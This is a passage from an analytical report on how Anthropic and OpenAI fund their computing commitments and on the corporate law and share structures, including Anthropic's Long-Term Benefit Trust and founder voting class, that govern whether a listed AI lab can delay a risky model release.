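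By a rough calculation, Anthropic could pay for about $44 billion of computing a year from revenue, without the offering. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments*, 2026). Its other costs, excluding share-based pay and similar non-cash items, were about $5.7 billion, or 35 cents per dollar of revenue, which left 65 cents per dollar for computing. The $44 billion estimate applies that ratio to third-quarter revenue, which was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

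The table shows the annual revenue growth Anthropic would need to avoid running out of cash if it paid the commitments in equal yearly instalments and had revenue of $68 billion in the first year.

| Payment period | Yearly bill | Growth needed with $122 billion (no offering) | Growth needed with $240 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | $45 billion | Almost none | Almost none |
| 10 years | $90 billion | 20% a year | 9% a year |
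| 5 years | $179 billion | Cash runs out in the first year | 95% a year |

If the bills are spread over ten or twenty years, Anthropic could have paid them without the offering, even if it grew at a small fraction of its recent rate. If they are spread over five years, however, the first year's bill would exceed the $44 billion available by $135 billion. That shortfall is more than Anthropic had before it listed but less than it has now.

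The calculation unrealistically assumes that Anthropic raises no more money and buys no computing beyond what it has already ordered. Mowshowitz expects the company to need more computing, and it could have raised more money while staying private. Two more rounds the size of May's $65 billion round would have brought in more than the IPO and the private placement together.

### Which bills Anthropic could escape

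Tully adds up seven of the contracts, worth $630 billion, and finds that 70% of this, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable, so Anthropic has to pay it whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic could in principle cancel the other $189 billion, though some of those contracts may include termination fees.

The SpaceX contract is the easiest to leave. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, nearly $45 billion over the whole term, but either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Anthropic is therefore committed to less than $4 billion at any time. SpaceX, which owns a rival lab, can withdraw the computing capacity on the same notice.

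The agreement with Google, now worth about $121.3 billion, is much harder to escape. Going by the title of Dina's article, Anthropic must pay the difference if it buys less than it promised. Google might agree to let Anthropic use the capacity later, but a lab that needs to renegotiate because its sales have fallen has little bargaining power.

### OpenAI's sums

OpenAI depends much more on outside money. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), but its operating loss rose to $10.9 billion, from $10.1 billion in the second quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). OpenAI spent more than two dollars for each dollar of revenue.

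Even so, OpenAI may not need an IPO to survive 2027. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts projected cash burn (spending minus income) at $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, and investors had put another $11 billion into its current round by 6 November, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). If OpenAI has received all of this in cash, it would have about $48 billion left at the end of 2027.

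That forecast may be too optimistic, because OpenAI is burning about 80% more cash this year than it first expected. If it exceeded next year's forecast by the same proportion, it would end 2027 with about $16 billion, enough for a few months' spending. It would have to arrange new funding well before then.

The years after 2027 are harder to finance. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion through 2030. The figure is uncertain. Deutscher cites a July report of more than $665 billion, and the computing target OpenAI gave investors rose from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). The July presentation projected a total cash burn of $278 billion, more than twice what OpenAI raised in March.

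To cover $750 billion of computing from revenue between 2027 and 2030, OpenAI would need to earn $50 billion in 2027, double its revenue every year to reach $400 billion in 2030, and spend all of it on computing, leaving nothing for salaries. Revenue has recently stopped growing. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that it stayed at about $50 billion a year for two months, although the company had expected at least $70 billion by the end of December. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of the $750 billion it could cancel, so the real gap may be smaller.

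OpenAI began talks about its current funding round after Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*, so it was using private money in place of an IPO. It had raised $15 billion by 12 November if the CNBC figure in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) is right, but Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*, still put the total at about $11 billion on 2 December. She links the delay to Anthropic's listing, which lets investors check OpenAI's asking price against a competitor with published accounts. Once one lab is public, the others may find it harder to raise private money on a good story alone.

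### Suppliers, lenders and parents

Cloud and chip companies have offered labs sums that once only the stock market could provide. In April 2026 Amazon, which had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic, promised it up to $25 billion more, with $5 billion immediately and the rest depending on milestones, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. In return, Anthropic agreed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services.

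Amazon therefore puts in at most $33 billion and gets back at least three times as much in sales. The arrangement helps a lab that is short of cash now but adds to its bills later. The supplier also benefits when the lab uses as much computing as possible, regardless of what the safety team would prefer. OpenAI has been in a similar position with Microsoft, which owns part of the company. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft.

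A lab could also borrow by selling ordinary bonds, though these suit a company with steady cash flow better than one that burns $45 billion a year. Debt leaves existing owners in control, but the lab has to make its payments even in a bad year, whereas it never has to repay shareholders.

A rich parent company can fund a lab from the profits of an older business, as Alphabet does for Google DeepMind with search advertising. Even those profits have limits. Axios reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. The lab also gives up more independence than it would in an IPO, because the parent can replace its leaders or take over its research at any time.

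### Smaller programmes

Some labs have tried to get by on less money. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with a plan to sell nothing until it had built a safe system more capable than people. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, mostly from venture investors. By the end of that year it had released no product, so it didn't have to buy chips to serve customers. Its investors still expect a return eventually, and outsiders can't easily tell whether its research is near the frontier.

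DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, started with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million in rented chip time, excluding earlier research and experiments and the cost of running the model afterwards. DeepSeek is still private. Its models have been influential and very cheap, but it has mostly followed the leading American labs, and following is cheaper because others have already found out what works.

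Anthropic has published evidence that a lab can train a leading model without the largest budget. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributed most of the recent improvement in models to better algorithms.

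A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs around 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so the run would take about 70 million chip-hours at $2 an hour. This cost is less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of the year, so a private company could easily pay for several such runs.

Most of Anthropic's computing bill must therefore come from running models for customers, research experiments, and the few models that took more than 10²⁶ operations. Customers pay for the first, so a lab with fewer customers would need less computing. Research is harder to cut because researchers find better algorithms partly by training many experimental models, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His statement is good evidence against the idea that a lab needs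 stock market money to buy the chips for each new model, but it doesn't show that a lab could stay at the frontier on a small research budget.

### Survival, the frontier and early holders

Anthropic did not need the offering to survive, because it had $122 billion and positive cash flow. It had $895.4 billion in commitments, but it could have signed fewer contracts.

The argument that a lab needs public money to stay at the frontier is stronger, though it depends on a forecast. If competitors keep buying more computing and revenue growth slows, $240 billion gives Anthropic much more room for error than $122 billion. The May funding round already had a similar purpose. Anthropic's announcement of the round, which the Singaporean state investor GIC also published, listed new agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom.

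OpenAI may soon need new capital just to keep operating at its present scale, but most of the need comes from its plans for frontier AI. It could cut its spending and still be a very large business, with more than 100 million paying users according to Huxiu.

Early holders sold 23.6 million of the 1,127 million shares in Anthropic's offering, about 2%, according to Anthropic. That figure understates how much the offering was meant to help early holders sell, since many more of them can sell on the exchange later. Those sales raise no money for the company. A private lab would struggle to find buyers for the hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of shares that Anthropic's staff and backers now hold.

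### Bills that don't depend on a listing

Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's costs are fixed for years, while its customers can leave at any time. Prices are also falling. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

A lab in this position is under pressure to keep up its sales, whoever owns it. If Anthropic paid its commitments over ten years, the bill would be about $1.7 billion a week, or roughly $10 billion during a six-week delay. Some of that spending would still be useful, because chips reserved for training can serve existing customers or run safety experiments. But if a long pause drove customers to a competitor, Anthropic would have the same bills and less revenue. It would owe Google the same amount under their contract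 whether its shares were publicly traded or held by venture funds.

Money from an IPO eases this pressure at first. Anthropic never has to repay it, and with $240 billion in reserve it can afford to lose some sales. But a lab that expects to raise $100 billion can also sign larger contracts, and Anthropic's known commitments grew nearly fivefold in the five months before it listed. Much of that growth probably reflects demand for Claude and the high price of computing rented at short notice. But if the prospect of a listing encouraged some of it, the IPO has added to the pressure through Anthropic's bills as well as its share price.

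## The law: what directors of a listed lab owe shareholders

A lab with large fixed costs loses money whenever it holds back a model. Many people believe that the directors of a listed company can't legally make that choice because they must maximise profit, even every quarter if necessary. Jia's *The LLM Public Offering* cites the usual authority for this view, *Dodge v. Ford*, a 1919 Michigan case that Jia reads as requiring directors to put shareholder returns ahead of social aims.

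Dodge v. Ford gives less support than its fame suggests to the belief that directors must maximise profit. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends, saying he wanted to employ more people and sell cheaper cars. The court made the company pay about $19 million in dividends, but it refused to stop Ford from building a huge new plant, saying that judges are not business experts. The case was also decided under Michigan law, which matters less here than Delaware law because Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies. Delaware has no rule that directors must maximise profit in any particular quarter or year.

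### The business judgment rule

Directors owe a duty of loyalty, which means acting in good faith for the company rather than for themselves, and a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide. Lori Will, a judge on the Delaware court that hears many of America's largest corporate disputes, describes the purpose of both duties as long-term value for shareholders, in contrast to "short-term market pressures driven by immediate returns" (Will, *Back to Basics*, 2026).

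When a shareholder challenges a decision, the court starts from the business judgment rule, a presumption that the directors did their duty. If most of the directors had no conflict of interest, looked at the important information and acted in good faith, the court upholds the decision without judging whether it was right, even if it turned out badly. Delaware's guide, *The Delaware Way*, explains that directors breach the duty of care only through gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. A company's charter can also free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty.

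Will argues that without this rule, boards would avoid risk because any failed bet could end in a lawsuit. The rule protects cautious and bold decisions equally. Kennedys' *Reinforcing the shield* (2026), a law firm's review of recent cases, confirms that honest mistakes remain protected.

A board can treat the interests of employees, customers and the public as "a means, but not an end", in Will's words. It may spend money on safety because an accident would drive customers away, or because the best researchers prefer to work at a careful lab. A board can justify almost any safety measure on grounds like these.

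### What craigslist's owners did wrong

The directors of an ordinary company get into legal trouble when they openly reject shareholder value as a goal. The classifieds site craigslist charged for only a few kinds of ads, and its controlling owners, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, had little interest in earning more. eBay bought 28.4% of the company in 2004 and later launched a competing site. In 2008 Newmark and Buckmaster, as directors, took three measures against eBay without warning it.

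The opinion in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), on the Delaware Courts website, sets these out. The directors staggered the board's elections so that eBay could no longer choose a director by itself. They issued new shares on terms that eBay declined, which reduced its stake to 24.9%. They also adopted a "poison pill", a plan to issue many very cheap new shares if eBay bought more stock or an outsider acquired 15%.

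Newmark and Buckmaster defended the pill as a way to preserve craigslist's culture of public service after their deaths. The court rejected this defence, holding that directors who choose a for-profit company are "bound by the fiduciary duties and standards that accompany that form" (quoted in Boatright 2017, *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark*). It cancelled the pill and the share issue but let the staggered elections stand (Potter Anderson, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*).

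eBay's lawsuit was about those three measures and not about craigslist's prices, and the site went on giving most of its advertisements away. Boatright argues that the result depended on unusual features of the case that craigslist and similar companies could have avoided. A lab's directors could avoid them fairly easily by explaining how their safety policy serves the company in the long run. That is harder if they believe a particular precaution will never pay for itself.

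### Selling the company

An ordinary board loses most of its freedom once it decides to sell control for cash. In 1985 the cosmetics company Revlon was resisting a takeover by Pantry Pride, which had raised its offer to $56.25 a share. Revlon's board agreed to sell to the investment firm Forstmann Little for $57.25 a share, partly because Forstmann promised to support the price of some notes (a form of debt) that Revlon had issued. Delaware's Supreme Court held in 1986 that the directors had become "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders", as a later Delaware ruling, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, recounts (Laster, 2024). Protecting the noteholders might have helped Revlon borrow in future if it had stayed independent, but the shareholders were about to be bought out and would not have benefited.

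Directors can still refuse to sell at all. In 2011 a Delaware court let the board of Airgas, a gas supplier, keep its poison pill against a $70-a-share offer that many shareholders wanted to accept. The court found that the directors had good reason to think the company was worth more. Another buyer agreed to pay $143 a share in 2015.

Twitter's directors chose to sell to Musk, who offered $54.20 a share in April 2022. The board adopted a poison pill the day after his offer but accepted it within two weeks. When Musk tried to back out in July, after technology shares had fallen, the board sued to make him complete the purchase. Because the price was good for shareholders, the directors were trying to force control of a major public forum on a buyer who no longer wanted it.

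Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses the sale to explain why a lab might want a different legal form. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), he imagines directors who distrust Musk but receive an offer so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would breach their duties. "This is the situation that the public benefit charter is trying to avoid," he said. The Airgas case shows that an ordinary company's board is freer to refuse than this implies, but only if it honestly believes that shareholders would do better by waiting. The directors of a lab organized as an ordinary company couldn't reject a very high cash bid solely because the bidder planned to abandon safety testing.

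### The public benefit corporation, step by step

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must also consider the public. The rules for PBCs are in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) describes Anthropic as set to be the most valuable PBC.

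The charter of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must name at least one specific public benefit. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. The statute does not specify how much weight each gets, so a board could nearly always favour shareholders, or nearly always favour the public, and still claim to be balancing all three.

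The test for a balancing decision is very lenient. Directors satisfy their duties if the decision is informed, free of conflicts and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This is close to the business judgment rule, except that directors may treat the public's interests as ends in themselves. Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself give a director a conflict. If a director has no conflict, a failure to balance isn't disloyalty unless the charter makes it so. A charter clause that protects directors from damages for carelessness will therefore normally cover it.

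At least every two years, the company must send shareholders a statement with its public benefit objectives, its standards for measuring progress, the relevant facts and an assessment of its success. The board sets the objectives and chooses the standards, so the company assesses itself against its own criteria. The statute doesn't require an outside audit or publication, though a charter can require both. A statement sent to the shareholders of a large listed company is unlikely to stay private anyway.

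Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Listing therefore made it much easier for shareholders to sue Anthropic over this duty. At May's private valuation of $965 billion, a 2% stake was worth about $19 billion, while $2 million would have bought about 24,000 shares at the IPO price. Open Casebook notes that suing an ordinary corporation is still easier, because shareholders need no minimum holding.

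A company can also stop being a PBC. Under the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), a company needed the approval of two-thirds of its voting stock to become a PBC or to stop being one. Lawmakers removed this requirement in 2020. The board now proposes a change to the charter, and a simple majority of the voting stock must approve it unless the charter requires a larger one. Shareholders can't propose the change themselves, but they may be able to elect directors who will. Musk's xAI, which began as a PBC under Nevada's similar law, had given up the status by May 2024. CNBC reported the change more than a year later, so a private lab can drop the status without the public noticing. A listed lab would have to tell its shareholders before they voted.

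### The people named in the purpose

Anthropic's stated purpose is to benefit humanity, but under the statute, directors don't owe a person a duty just because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Customers, employees and safety organisations therefore can't sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty unless they also own enough shares. Someone harmed by a model might sue the company for compensation, but that claim would concern the injury, not how the board weighed the risks. OpenAI's charter adds a stricter duty for safety decisions.

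Listing would let a group worried about AI safety buy $2 million of Anthropic's shares and sue as a shareholder if the board later approved a reckless release. The group would have to show that no sensible person would have approved the release, which would be very hard while competitors were selling similar models.

### A shareholder who owned the whole market

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued the company's directors, including Mark Zuckerberg, for running Meta as if its shareholders owned nothing else. He was trying to establish a legal duty based on the economic argument about universal owners, who hold shares in nearly every listed company. Institutions held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and most of them also had money in the rest of the economy.

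The complaint drew on leaked company documents, including an internal finding that heavier Instagram use worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. The board had pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety, and McRitchie replied that Meta had spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021. He also argued that the directors' large holdings of Meta stock gave them a conflict of interest, because they gained from Meta's profits without sharing enough of the wider losses.

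In April 2024 the judge, Travis Laster, dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to people as shareholders in that one company, whatever else those shareholders own. Many of Revlon's noteholders had probably been its shareholders too, yet the court in that case gave their notes no weight. In takeovers, judges ask whether the target's shareholders got a good price, although an investor who owns both companies gains little from a high price. Delaware courts also generally favor directors owning shares, because directors then gain or lose along with other shareholders.

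Laster doubted that the change would help society much. He cited Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock's point that people who own several competing companies may profit if all of them produce less and charge more. If such owners slowed the race between AI labs, customers might likewise get less and pay more. He thought harm to outsiders was mainly a matter for regulation. A company that disagrees can write the wider duty into its charter.

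The ruling still lets directors consider harm to society when it could damage the company in the long run. It also bars them from knowingly breaking the law, even when the fine is smaller than the profit, and this stricter rule could matter more to AI labs. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A lab with billions of dollars at stake could easily afford that, but the directors of a Delaware company would breach their duty of loyalty if they chose to break the law and pay the penalty. The lab could change its framework, but it would have to publish and justify the change.

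### A six-month delay in court

Suppose a listed lab worth $2 trillion has finished a new model. Its safety team can't rule out that the model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, so the board delays the release for six months. Revenue falls by $20 billion, and a shareholder sues the directors.

The shareholder would be suing on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to the company. Someone with $2 million of shares owns a millionth of this lab, so even if the directors could somehow pay $20 billion, her part would be worth $20,000. She would also normally have to show that at least half of the board was too conflicted, or too exposed to liability, to decide fairly whether the company should sue, and many such cases fail at this stage.

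If the lab is an ordinary corporation, a shareholder with a single share can bring the claim. The directors would answer that they read the test results, estimated the cost and concluded that an accident could ruin the company. Even if the whole $20 billion would have been profit, the delay pays for itself if it reduces the chance of losing a $2 trillion company by one percentage point. The directors don't need to prove that it did, because the court asks only whether their judgment was honest and informed.

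If the lab is a PBC, the shareholder needs $2 million of stock, alone or with others, to sue. The directors can use the same defence, or they can admit that the delay will never pay off for shareholders and say they ordered it to protect the public. The company's statements to investors would also help them. At Anthropic's listing, for example, Amodei spoke of "an obsession with safety and public benefit", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), so buyers had some warning.

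| Directors' reason or conduct | Ordinary corporation | PBC |
|---|---|---|
| They think an accident would cost the company more than the delay | Directors should win | Directors should win |
| They expect shareholders to lose permanently but want to protect the public | Directors could lose | Directors should win |
| They decide without looking at the evidence | Possible breach of care, usually without damages | Possible breach of care, usually without damages |
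| Most of them own large stakes in a rival that gains from the delay | Directors must show that they acted fairly | Directors lose the statute's protection |

The PBC form makes a clear difference in the second row. Few real decisions may fall in that row, because directors who fear a catastrophe can usually point to the damage it would do to their own company. But the form matters when the expected harm falls almost entirely on outsiders, or when a rich bidder offers to buy the lab.

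The same rules would protect the board if it released the model at once and earned the $20 billion. Corporate law allows directors to be cautious in both kinds of company but does not require it. In an ordinary corporation, the directors can say that they judged the risk small and the profit large. In a PBC, they can add that customers benefit from the model and that rivals already sell something similar. Delaware's courts have rarely applied the balancing test, so these predictions are less certain for a PBC, but the test's wording favours the board whether it releases the model or holds it back.

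The law does require directors to monitor a company's risks to some extent. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. A lab's directors might face a similar claim if nobody ever reported to them on dangerous capabilities. Fan and Nguyen would go further and amend corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. Either rule would make it harder for directors to say they didn't know about a risk, but they could still decide to accept it.

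### Pressure that needs no lawsuit

Even if the business judgment rule protects directors in court, shareholders with enough votes can remove them over a delay without giving a reason. A delay can also put pressure on directors through its effect on the share price and staff pay, and it may attract a takeover bid. A PBC's directors can refuse the bid, but if the bidder gets them voted out, their replacements can accept it.

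Evidence from takeovers suggests that letting directors consider groups other than shareholders changes little on its own. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), by Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, examined more than 100 private equity buyouts under state laws that let directors take account of employees and other groups. It found that directors negotiated gains for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but rarely any protection for the other groups. A PBC's directors might do better, since these companies had no public benefit in their charters, but the directors in the study had similar legal freedom.

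Tallarita has since turned to AI labs, arguing in a 2023 essay for *Harvard Business Review* that even inventive governance would struggle to restrain the profit motive. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, Frazier (2026) discussed Anthropic's prospectus with Tallarita, including what could make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

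Shareholders have little chance of vetoing a lab's safety mission through the courts, although Anthropic's was called "a safety mission Wall Street can veto" in the headline of Gioino's (2026) article on Fried and Reiter's study of mission guardians. Whether shareholders could veto it by voting depends on who elects the directors, and at Anthropic and OpenAI ordinary shareholders don't choose a majority of the board.

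## Who can overrule whom at Anthropic and OpenAI

At Anthropic, a trust chooses most of the directors, and seven co-founders decide almost everything else that shareholders vote on. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation chooses every director. The governing documents are good evidence of the powers each party has. Nobody has yet used most of those powers, so it is hard to predict from the documents what any party would do.

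### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company's five classes of stock. Two have only one share each, and three carry no claim on profits.

| Class | Holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders, including the co-founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
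| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few limited matters |

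*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that it makes no sense to add the powers of Class T and Class F together, because they apply to different votes. The Trust has no vote on general matters, and the co-founders have no vote on the directors the Trust elects. Together, the Trust and the co-founders elect the whole board. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

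The co-founders' voting power has little to do with how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of them holds about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has roughly 18 billion shares, so each owns a little over 1% and the seven own about 9%. An earlier Reuters report, in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026), relayed an estimate of 2% for Amodei. If they give away 80% of their equity as promised, the seven will own less than 2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the general vote. Issuing more shares can't dilute Class F.

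The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, notes that a majority of them decides how to vote the share, so any four are enough. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, isn't a member and has no vote.

Anthropic created this arrangement for the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its existing shareholders to approve it. Before that, the co-founders had no guarantee of a voting majority once the company sold new shares. Going public therefore increased their formal power over other shareholders, whereas people usually fear that an IPO will reduce founders' power.

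*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under contracts filed with the prospectus, two charities that own Anthropic stock have given Dario Amodei irrevocable proxies to vote their shares. Employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a competitor. Class E pays nothing, so they lose only a vote, but the rule keeps rivals' staff from having a say in Anthropic's affairs.

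### Partners without votes

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry no votes, and Amazon has also agreed to cap its stake at 12%. If either company sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A shares, which do carry votes. The sale would dilute the 49.9% of the vote that existing Class A holders share, but it would not reduce the co-founders' voting power.

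These partners have other ways to influence Anthropic. Rijo reports that Google can make up to $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, which are blacked out in the published contract. Google invested $10 billion through the private placement, and Zinner (2026) writes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that another $10 billion remained available afterwards, subject to conditions. Broadcom has promised up to $42 billion in notes to cover rent on chips. The interest rate is normally 9%, but 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

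A long pause in sales might therefore cost Anthropic some of its funding as well as its revenue. Neither the Trust nor the co-founders could prevent this by voting. The same contracts would also bind a private company.

### The Trust's path to a board majority

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, when it raised its Series C round. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees independent enough to weigh the public's interests alongside those of shareholders. The Trust's power to elect directors was to grow in stages until it could elect a majority of the board.

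Under the original design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who helped to design the Trust, calls the whole arrangement "a kind of modest experiment" and says the override protected shareholders if the trustees behaved badly. The required supermajority would grow over time, as the trustees gained experience and the technology became more powerful.

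Anthropic didn't publish the size of the supermajority. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argued that this made the safeguard impossible to assess. Amazon and Google might have owned so much of the company that a few investors could dissolve the Trust whenever it opposed them. This worry was reasonable at the time, but it is weaker now that the strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

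The Trust gained its full right to elect four of seven directors, but it has had trouble keeping the seats filled. It appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. Another of its appointees, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous loops, found that the Trust still hadn't replaced Kreps by 7 October, so it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Amodei, break tied votes on a board that the Trust was supposed to control.

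### The trustees and directors

By late October, four of the five trustees' seats were filled:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director at GiveWell, which rates charities.
- Richard Fontaine heads a think tank on defence and foreign policy, the Center for a New American Security.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.
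- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October.

Trustees can come and go quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the Trust, but he was not on Lichtenberg's list nine months later. The existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company said when Fontaine joined. Anthropic therefore has some influence over the selection of the people who are meant to choose its board.

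None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may suit its main job of choosing directors, but trustees who had to judge whether a model is safe to release would depend heavily on advice from others, including Anthropic's own staff.

The six directors whom loops listed in October were:

- Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, elected by the common shareholders.
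- Yasmin Razavi, elected by the holders of preferred stock, the class that private investors usually buy.
- Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, elected by the Trust.

Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director. Liddell, who worked in the first Trump White House, sits with Narasimhan on the board's safety and risk committee.

The Trust's power to choose most of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which exempts it from some Nasdaq rules, including one that requires a nominating committee made up of independent directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on its nominating committee.

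### Changing or ending the Trust

Days before the filing, the *Wall Street Journal* complained that Anthropic hadn't disclosed the rules under which the Trust could fill the board and block important decisions (translated in Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, 2026). The listing then forced the company to file the trust agreement, which outsiders had wanted to see for three years, as an exhibit to its prospectus.

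Shareholders can't easily abolish the Trust by amending the company's charter, because only the board can propose an amendment and the Trust chooses most of the board. The charter that loops examined in October had no clause letting other shareholders override the Trust. It allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock only if the Trust agreed and several classes of shareholders approved by a supermajority. Loops concluded that any way to remove the Trust against its will had to be in the trust agreement.

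After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the co-founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the structure as very hard to change because several parties have to agree. Both accounts can be true if Class F and Class E must both consent. They also suggest that the power to override the Trust has moved since 2023 from investors in general to the people who run the company and work there.

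Reports before the filing put the threshold for overriding the Trust at 85% of shareholders' votes. It isn't clear whether that figure still applies, since it predates the co-founders' special share and the employees' class. It would need checking against the trust agreement before being quoted as the current rule.

If an 85% test did survive, its effect would depend on whether Class F counts towards it:

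- If Class F counts, the co-founders supply 50.1 points and need another 34.9 from the Class A holders, or about 70% of all Class A votes. Nobody could override the Trust without them.
- If Class F doesn't count, 85% of Class A votes would have to support the change. The co-founders would need most of the public on their side, and other shareholders might be able to act without them.

Outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the "Non-Trust Voting Shares" for a year and keep that much throughout the lawsuit, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). Those shares exclude Class F and any shares owned by trustees. At the IPO price, 10% of the Class A stock would cost about $100 billion, while a group needs only $2 million of shares to sue over the directors' duty to balance profit and public benefit.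 In practice, only the trustees, the company and the co-founders are likely to enforce the Trust's terms, since each has a separate right to do so.

### When the co-founders' control ends

Class F disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven co-founders still at the company. Until then, a majority of those who remain controls the Class F share. If four leave, two of the last three could cast 50.1% of the general vote. Their control has no age limit or expiry date, and they can keep it even if they sell or give away nearly all their stock.

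If the co-founders can't reach a majority among themselves, Class F votes generally follow those of Class A holders, so public shareholders would decide the result.

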